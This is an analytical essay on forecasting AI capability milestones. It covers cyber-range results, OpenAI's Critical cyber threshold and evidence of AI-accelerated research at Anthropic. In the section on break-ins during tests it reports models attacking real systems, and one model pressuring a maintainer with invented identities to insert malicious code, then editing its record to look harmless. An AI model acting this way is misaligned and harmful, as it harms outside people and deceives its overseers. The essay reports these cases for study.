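AISI put weaknesses in both of those networks. Its next and hardest range, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional research company with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

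GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's forecast was thus wrong by at least three and a half months. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

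GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. On the logistic curve with β = 1, the horizon must grow 81-fold for the chance of success on a task to rise from 10% to 90%. That is 6.3 doublings, or about 23 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, whereas OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time in about two months.

An agent's repeated attempts at one task tend to all succeed or all fail, so its success rate on a specific attack will probably rise suddenly, even if average horizons grow smoothly. The date of that rise is also harder to predict than the average horizon.

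Zero Energy is hard to place on a time-horizon scale in any case. When AISI built the range, nobody knew how to reach its goal, so there was no known solution on which to time an expert. Tasks that consist of finding out whether something is possible have no established human completion time, and some of the most serious attacks are of this kind.

### What the ranges leave out

The most important omission is human defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for triggering alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to intrusions.

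Zero Energy was also easier than a real company in other ways. Help Net Security notes that AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems directly, without first breaking into the outer ones. Some differences made it harder, because real networks often contain old equipment and careless users, and many are less secure than this one.

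The little evidence there is about stealth suggests much slower progress. The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI published its results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time at network attack simulations and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

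If evasion is improving this slowly, it could become the main obstacle to attacks on well-defended organisations, and horizons on undefended tests would no longer help predict when such attacks become feasible. But a single comparison between two models can't establish a trend. Under the retry formula, the required success rate also depends on how many failures defenders notice, and no published range has measured this.

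Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, similarly said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that neglect basic security. For those networks, AI may already have crossed the threshold that forecasters are trying to date.

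### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety framework has two relevant cyber levels, High and Critical. Under it, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

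OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High. In early August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the model's release. OpenAI now rates both Astra models Critical, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

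OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a task length, so a forecaster would have had to choose one. The table shows what METR's trends would have implied in January 2026, starting from the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5.

| Assumed length of a Critical-level attack | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Work week (40 hours) | December 2026 | August 2027 |
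| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | October 2028 |

The top left cell is exactly right, but a forecaster would have had little reason to choose it. A new kind of attack on a hardened target sounds more like a month of expert work than two and a half days, and a forecaster who chose a month would have predicted a date more than a year too late on the faster trend. Choosing the task length after the event would make the method look far more accurate than it was.

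AISI's own measure would have given a still later date. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to an 80% horizon of 20 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which at 4.7 months each gives March 2028. The strict token limit, the high success rate and a starting model behind the frontier each make the projected date later. All three are defensible measurement choices, but in a warning about hazards, projecting too late a date is the more dangerous error.

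It is also debatable whether any model has crossed the threshold, and if so when. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", and OpenAI said it as a precaution. AISI considers its Zero Energy results support for the Critical rating, but Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets suggests otherwise. The disagreement is largely about what counts as "hardened", such as whether a network with good security settings but nobody on duty qualifies.

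### From the first capable model to capable attackers

A developer's threshold concerns what a model can do with its safeguards off, but criminals using the public version face refusals and monitoring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, limit how long such protection lasts. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives January to April 2027 for an open model of similar ability. The NCSC expects this during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The lag was longer on the ranges than on the narrow tasks, so April is more plausible than January.

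Attacks in which a person takes part can also become possible before the dates projected for autonomous attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available agents could do complex offensive tasks that novices and fairly technical users had failed to do with the chatbots of 2025. RAND also warns that tests of offence alone leave out what AI does for defenders. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview point to GPT-5.5, which was about as capable on many cyber benchmarks and whose launch led to no catastrophe. Damage depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, which can stay the same while both quickly become more capable.

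### Break-ins during tests

During cyber tests in 2026, models also broke into real systems outside the test ranges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases involving Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI also reported an incident, and has said that GPT-6 Astra had no part in exploiting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

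AISI had an incident of its own in July. It had given agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

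Anthropic's cases are direct evidence that models can break into some real systems unaided, which no test on a simulated network could establish. They are weak evidence of how often models would succeed, because nobody chose the targets to be representative and successful break-ins get more attention than failed ones. Nobody timed a person on the same work either, so the incidents can't be used to test a doubling time.

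In AISI's case, the agent kept up a multi-step plan over several days and failed because a person was suspicious. The ranges leave out human suspicion. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Some task prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. In other runs, agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

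## Automated AI research: projections and results

AI research is the other field where events have caught up with forecasts based on time horizons. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model began as an extrapolation of METR's horizons, had thought a speed-up this large was very unlikely so soon.

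### The thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is roughly two years of progress in one year, with AI as a plausible cause. It doesn't depend on how much of the work people still do, so a company could cross it with researchers directing every experiment, as long as AI made them fast enough.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by whether a company would prefer AI to human workers. With an Automated Coder, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would prefer the AI on its own to the best human research team working without AI. The second milestone also requires research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. A company with an Automated Coder might still need people for that.

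Like Anthropic's threshold, neither milestone specifies a task length.

### Choosing a horizon for the Automated Coder

The project's December 2025 model started from METR's chart. The forecaster guessed what 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need and extended the trend until it reached that horizon. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that this extrapolation set the model's estimate of how much effective compute the milestone requires. A simulation then estimated when companies would have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and investment and for AI speeding up the research.

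The required horizon was a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut it from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Claude Mythos Preview, which came out that month, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. A work year is 500 times as long, which is nine doublings, or three years at four months per doubling. At that steady rate, the horizon would reach the one-year requirement in spring 2029. To reach it by mid-2028, each doubling would have to take about 8% less time than the one before, so Kokotajlo's date already assumed acceleration.

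The shorter doubling time did more to bring his date forward than the lower requirement did. Under steady growth, cutting the requirement to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months saves more than a year over nine doublings.

The table repeats the exercise with the figures from the 40-hour example. It assumes that the 80% horizon is 8 hours in mid-September 2026, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and that the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

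| 80% horizon required | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Work month | January 2028 | October 2027 |
| Work year | February 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three work years | July 2029 | August 2028 |
| Ten work years | February 2030 | October 2028 |

The top row applies if agents could split any software project into month-long pieces, and the bottom row applies if working on a large code base requires years of accumulated knowledge. Under steady growth, the dates in these rows are 25 months apart. None of the dates is adjusted for the real-work gap, which should be large here because an Automated Coder replaces insiders who know the code.

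### Extrapolating uplift instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shifted most of the weight in its forecasts from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. One reason was the dispute over how sharply horizons would accelerate. The project also no longer believed that anyone could say which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. It expected uplift to stay closer to an exponential trend, and was more confident about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. It gave some weight to a third method, extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue.

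An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one. If it doubles every *D* months, then

$$\text{months to target} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{target}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this projects an Automated Coder in May 2028, close to his earlier projection from time horizons.

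Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months to the wait. The wait depends much more on today's uplift, which is very hard to measure. With an uplift of 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, the wait falls to 13 months. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it rises to 44 months. The Automated Coder could therefore arrive at any time between September 2027 and spring 2030, even without accounting for errors in the doubling time.

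The figure of 1.04 comes from a trial in which METR (2026) timed open-source programmers on tasks with and without AI. In METR's first such study, in early 2025, AI made programmers 19% slower. In the later trial, AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the first study (an uplift of about 1.2) and by 4% for new recruits (about 1.04). Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thinks the true uplift could be much higher, because programmers who gain most from AI were less willing to take part or to submit the tasks where it helps them most.

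Staff surveys probably err in the other direction. Reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo used a much slower rate, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date and partly out of deference to colleagues who doubted such fast growth. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold uplift for all work very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

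Estimating AI's effect on research from the amount of code written, rather than from opinions, requires strong assumptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argued that the figure still implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the research. Kwa had to assume that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when an AI writes it, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed.

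The uplift method therefore replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point. This is still an improvement, because researchers could measure today's uplift with better experiments but cannot yet test what time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages that Zvi quotes, the data included test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in training, headcounts, computing power, code output, surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share with METR.

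The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and without certain models, and that almost every version gave a ratio near two.

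Overall, METR also judged that progress had roughly doubled, but only on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

METR then estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez said they could not explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own.

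Lifland and colleagues infer from these findings that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires raising each employee's output by much more than 1.7-fold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power mattered equally, progress would grow with the square root of labor, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would take 2.9 times the labor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their rating for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. On the same assumption, that would speed up progress 3.5-fold,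 which is above METR's entire range. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them in quick, informal polls.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means outsiders have almost no basis for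 accepting the 80% figure other than METR's reputation.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its August risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which had also read a private version, concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the company's private numbers.

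According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company was still evaluating the implications.

In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found the staff survey too small and its questions too coarse. It also said the argument overlooked that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it, a criticism that looks well founded in hindsight.

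### Rising inputs, a larger model and catching up

The rival explanation is that Anthropic's progress sped up because more resources went into it, as Imas and Garicano argue for the wider acceleration. METR is confident about training compute, but that addresses only part of this argument because it leaves out money, staff, data and the computing power used for experiments. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. If its estimate is right, AI became the main cause during 2026, but outsiders can't confirm this because the evidence isn't public.

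A single large model could also produce much of the apparent change. Toby Ord points out that the Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. After removing that jump, he finds that progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which would be below Anthropic's threshold. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

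Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, since its speed-up looks smaller when measured against their models than against its own past. Before METR's study, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised this possibility and that of a temporary rise in training compute. Todd suggested watching whether Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of 6 hours, which would amount to six months of progress in two. The model's horizon turned out to be about 4 hours. Epoch AI found an acceleration across the industry by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models, a change in what companies train that owes little to AI doing research.

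Even on Ord's reading, there is fairly good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up. AI's share of that speed-up is far less certain, but it matters most for a forecast because a speed-up from other causes is more likely to fade.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Before then, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines in the group, with a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. In August, the group's model produced its most aggressive forecast using his estimates. Even that forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

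| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads or does alone | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-accelerating research | Sometime in 2027 |
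| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

After weighing these results, every member of the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The dates agree, but they are much less independent than the table suggests, because nearly all the methods use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Fewer than one in 25 of the filtered model's simulations matched what happened, so the ones kept come from an extreme part of a model that may be wrong, and they were selected to match only one observation. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the median later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the original model but reached no strong conclusion.

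Projected dates for automating AI research depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human oversight, in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies usually follow as they spread, passes 90% in February 2027. Neither date would mark the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured, and the last few percent may be by far the hardest to automate.

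### Slower forecasts

Others expect the same milestones later. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies would not spend so much teaching models individual skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, if they were close to an AI that could learn on the job as people do. He found it implausible that an automated researcher without this basic ability would solve the problem of learning, which people have worked on for most of a century.

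METR's findings are compatible with his argument because they concern people who use AI as an assistant, and those people can supply the learning that the AI lacks. But his argument is less reassuring about Anthropic's threshold than about a Superhuman AI Researcher, since progress can double without an AI that learns like a person. Faster ordinary research may also lead to the missing ability sooner.

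Surveys of experts give much later dates, but for a broader milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI academic expected human-level AI in 2047 under one definition and in 2116 under another. The 69-year gap between the two wordings suggests that most respondents had not thought the question through, and the survey predates agents that can work for more than a few minutes. An average of forecasts from two sites gave even odds by 2030. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

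Forecasts based directly on time horizons fell in between. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of about three years to human-level AI and projected that research would speed up roughly twofold around the start of 2028. If METR is right about Anthropic, that speed-up came more than a year early. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

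### How the project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions since it published AI 2027 in April 2025. With median settings, the original model projected full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model projected it around 2032, while Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The dates moved slightly earlier in August, and in November the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

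The largest delay came mainly from the December model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding, and had little to do with new evidence. METR's report contradicts that estimate. Lifland had again chosen a later date than the model's, this time by a year and a half, which made his forecast worse if the November forecasts are right.

This record is a good reason to distrust the precision of any one update. A forecaster who had kept the April 2025 dates throughout would agree with the project today, but that doesn't mean those dates were better reasoned, and they have not yet proved correct.

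The project also compares events with the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026 it judged that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which implied an Automated Coder in 2028. In August it put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The scenario's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its account of mid-2026 had not because, as far as the project could tell, China had not merged its AI projects and made them a national priority.

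These grades come from the people who wrote the scenario, and they dropped some older predictions from the August assessment. The result also varies by measure. In August, the speed-up that AI gives to research was well behind the scenario, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the 2025 speed-up. By November, it was five months ahead, based on METR's figures. The speed-up can't have changed that much in three months, so the August estimate was too low, the November one is too high, or both.

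### What horizons missed

Horizon-based dates for Anthropic's threshold depend heavily on which horizon the forecaster assumes is sufficient. On the faster trend used above for OpenAI's Critical threshold, a forecaster in January 2026 who thought research would double in speed once agents could do work-week tasks at 50% success would have projected December 2026, which was about right. A forecaster who chose work-month tasks instead would have projected September 2027, and one who thought the doubling required an Automated Coder, with an 80% horizon of a work year, would have projected October 2029.

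The last of these choices would have missed by three years, though it would have seemed the most careful because it demands reliable work on long tasks. Horizons measure what agents can do alone, but Anthropic's researchers were working with their agents. They could try ten ideas at once, discard the failures and step in when an agent got stuck. An evaluator who waits for long horizons before worrying about the pace of research may therefore start worrying too late. A long horizon at a high success rate is still a sensible requirement for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to work without people.

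The acceleration did appear in time horizons, where METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6, nearly a factor of two. But much of that change had already happened by the end of 2025, when the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months. A fall from 4.3 months to 3.6 is a speed-up of only 1.2 times, well short of the 1.9 times that METR found in Anthropic's index. The two measurements cover different companies and tasks, so the discrepancy doesn't show that either is wrong.

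Future horizon measurements can help decide between the forecasts. In the 40-hour example, if growth stayed steady, agents would reach a work-month horizon in April 2027 and an 80% horizon of a work year in February 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would very probably require horizons to grow faster than that. For instance, if the doubling time immediately fell to 1.8 months, agents would reach a work month in January 2027. If the best models, including internal ones, still have 50% horizons of about a work week in the summer of 2027, the AI Futures Project's dates are almost certainly too early.

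## Combining the uncertainties into a range of dates

Every correction so far adds or removes doublings, so a forecaster can put them all into one sum:

$$\text{months to target} = D\,(n + e + r + g)$$

Here *D* is the doubling time and *n* is the number of doublings to the target, which is 2.06 from a work week to a work month. *e* is the error in the starting horizon, and is positive if agents are weaker than measured. *r* is the number of extra doublings needed for a higher success rate, and *g* is the number needed for the real-work gap. The table completes the 40-hour example for month-long tasks, counting from mid-September 2026. Its three cases are illustrations and have no assigned probabilities.

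| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a work month | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Error in the starting horizon | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Success rate | 0 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Real-work gap | 0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Total doublings | 0.9 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Months per doubling | 3 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Wait | 3 months | 22 months | 82 months |
| Date | December 2026 | July 2028 | July 2033 |

The starting error of 1.2 doublings corresponds to ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3. For the success rate, the middle case uses the usual fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the late case uses Claude Opus 4.5's much larger ratio. The late case also includes the full 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI. The middle case uses a factor of 3.5, which is roughly that gap divided by ten to allow for newcomers working more slowly.

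These cases partly describe different hazards. Searching copied software for flaws resembles METR's tests and allows many retries, so zero is a fair value for both *r* and *g*. Both values should be large for an AI running a business alone for a month. The middle case would suit an intrusion into a company network with security staff on duty. A forecaster who specifies the hazard can therefore rule out much of the range from 2026 to 2033.

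### Which inputs matter most

To see what drives the spread, we can change one input of the middle case at a time.

| Input | Range | Resulting dates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 to 7 months | April 2028 to April 2030 | 25 months |
| Real-work gap | 0 to 5 doublings | January 2028 to July 2029 | 18 months |
| Success rate | 0 to 3.4 doublings | November 2027 to November 2028 | 12 months |
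| Starting horizon | 1.2 doublings either way | March to December 2028 | 9 months |

The length of the hazardous task is also uncertain. If a forecaster estimates it at one work month but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the dates spread over 11 months, a wider range than the uncertainty in the starting horizon produces.

The doubling time matters more when more doublings remain. The late case is 59 months later than the middle one. The extra doublings alone would add 20 months, and the slower growth alone would add 21. The other 18 or so arise because the extra doublings are also slower.

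### Stacking pessimistic choices

A forecaster who takes the most cautious value for every input gets a very unlikely date. If each of four independent inputs has a 10% chance of being as unfavourable as in the late case, there is a one in 10,000 chance that all four are. The early case is unlikely for the same reason, since it combines an underestimated starting horizon with the fastest growth and no corrections.

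The late case also counts some of the same shortfall twice. Naam's adjusted figures put OpenAI's real-work horizon at 16 minutes at 80% success, which is 9.3 doublings short of a work month, but the late case uses 11.7. Naam's factor of 33 compares real work with an 80% test horizon of almost nine hours. If the test horizon is really shorter, because the starting figure is too high or the reliability ratio is unusually large, the gap between tests and real work is smaller too. The late case uses a shorter test horizon but still applies the full factor of 33, which adds 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at the late case's rate.

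The starting horizon is similarly linked to the success rate. The other reasonable curves that METR tried give a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon. At their largest, these two changes together would lower a model's starting horizon by 0.6 doublings and shrink the ratio between its two horizons by 1.6 doublings. Someone who lowers the starting horizon for this reason should also reduce *r*.

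### From three cases to a simulation

A simulation replaces each fixed value with a distribution. It draws a value for every input, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The 10th percentile of the results is the date by which the hazard has arrived in 10% of the runs.

METR has used this method in two ways. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues varied one source of error at a time, which shows how much each contributes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies eight inputs together, including how much AI research was already automated in January 2026 and how fast returns to software research diminish. Each input has a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. To find which inputs matter, METR also fixed one at a time while varying the others. Slow automation and strongly diminishing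 returns delay the predicted date most, and only both together would push it past 2036.

That model treats its basic assumptions as independent, which keeps it easy to understand. A forecast built on time horizons can't safely do the same, because of the links just described. The simplest remedy is to draw the starting horizon first and then calculate the real-work gap from it. The simulation should also apply one shared error to the horizons of all the AI models, since they were measured on the same tests.

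A reasonable centre for the distribution of the starting horizon is 40 hours, because two corrections roughly cancel. METR estimated that about 80% of its guessed task times are within a factor of four of the truth. Because these times are noisy, the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts raises them by a similar factor.

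A forecaster should give each type of growth curve a probability and run it separately, because averaging the curves' settings hides the disagreement between them. METR's note on its simpler model reports that changing one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how superexponential horizon growth is, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Similarly, each AI Futures Project forecaster assigns their own weights to the project's methods for dating an Automated Coder.

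A small version of this calculation doesn't even need a computer simulation. Suppose the total number of doublings has a normal distribution centred on the middle case's 6.2. Standard deviations of 0.94 for the starting horizon, 0.4 for the success rate and 1.6 for the real-work gap combine to

$$\sqrt{0.94^2+0.4^2+1.6^2}\approx 1.9.$$

This gives an 80% range of 3.8 to 8.6 doublings. The weights are 50% for steady growth at 3.6 months per doubling, 25% for growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 25% for a slowdown to seven months per doubling after one more doubling. These weights are invented. A full simulation would also include the links between inputs and a skewed distribution for the gap.

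| Chance that agents have reached the target | Date |
|---|---|
| 10% | October 2027 |
| 50% | July 2028 |
| 90% | April 2030 |

Raising the weight of the slowdown to 50%, and reducing the weight of steady growth to match, delays the 90% date by eight months and the median by four, but the 10% date by less than one. The early dates depend far more on what the hazard requires. If it requires a 50% success rate and there is no real-work gap, the 10% date is December 2026.

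This range is probably too narrow, because it assumes that one of the three curves is right. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, which is more than the 30 months between the 10% and 90% dates here. In the other direction, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's findings then implied. A forecaster could reserve a tenth of the probability for a much wider spread of dates, in case the model is wrong.

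### What the forecast must state

A date means little without the conditions attached to it. A full statement of the example might read as follows:

This forecast is for when a public AI model, working without human help, will succeed in 80% of attempts to break into company networks with security staff on duty. The longest part of each break-in that cannot be split would take a skilled newcomer a work month. If no company or government deliberately slows AI development, there is a 10% chance that this happens by October 2027, a 50% chance by July 2028 and a 90% chance by April 2030.

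Changing one condition can move the date by several months. The middle case comes eight months earlier if 50% success is enough, and two months earlier if the forecast is about internal models with a 60-day lead.

The type of work matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. METR's figure for its own tasks is about 40 hours, and OpenAI's success rates imply about two hours for its ordinary research. All three could be right, although the longest is well over a thousand times the shortest.

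### Planning by the early dates

Suppose a developer needs a year to build the safeguards for this hazard. If it plans by the median date, it starts in July 2027 and finishes in July 2028, with an even chance that the hazard arrives first. To plan by the 10% date, it would have had to start in October 2026. If it starts in early December 2026, it has about a one-in-seven chance of finishing too late.

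How early to plan depends on the costs of being early and late. Suppose each month of having the safeguards before they are needed costs *a*, and each month without them after the hazard arrives costs *b*. If *F* is the chance that the hazard has arrived by the planned completion date, finishing a month later saves about (1 − *F*)*a* and costs about *Fb*. The two balance when

$$F = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

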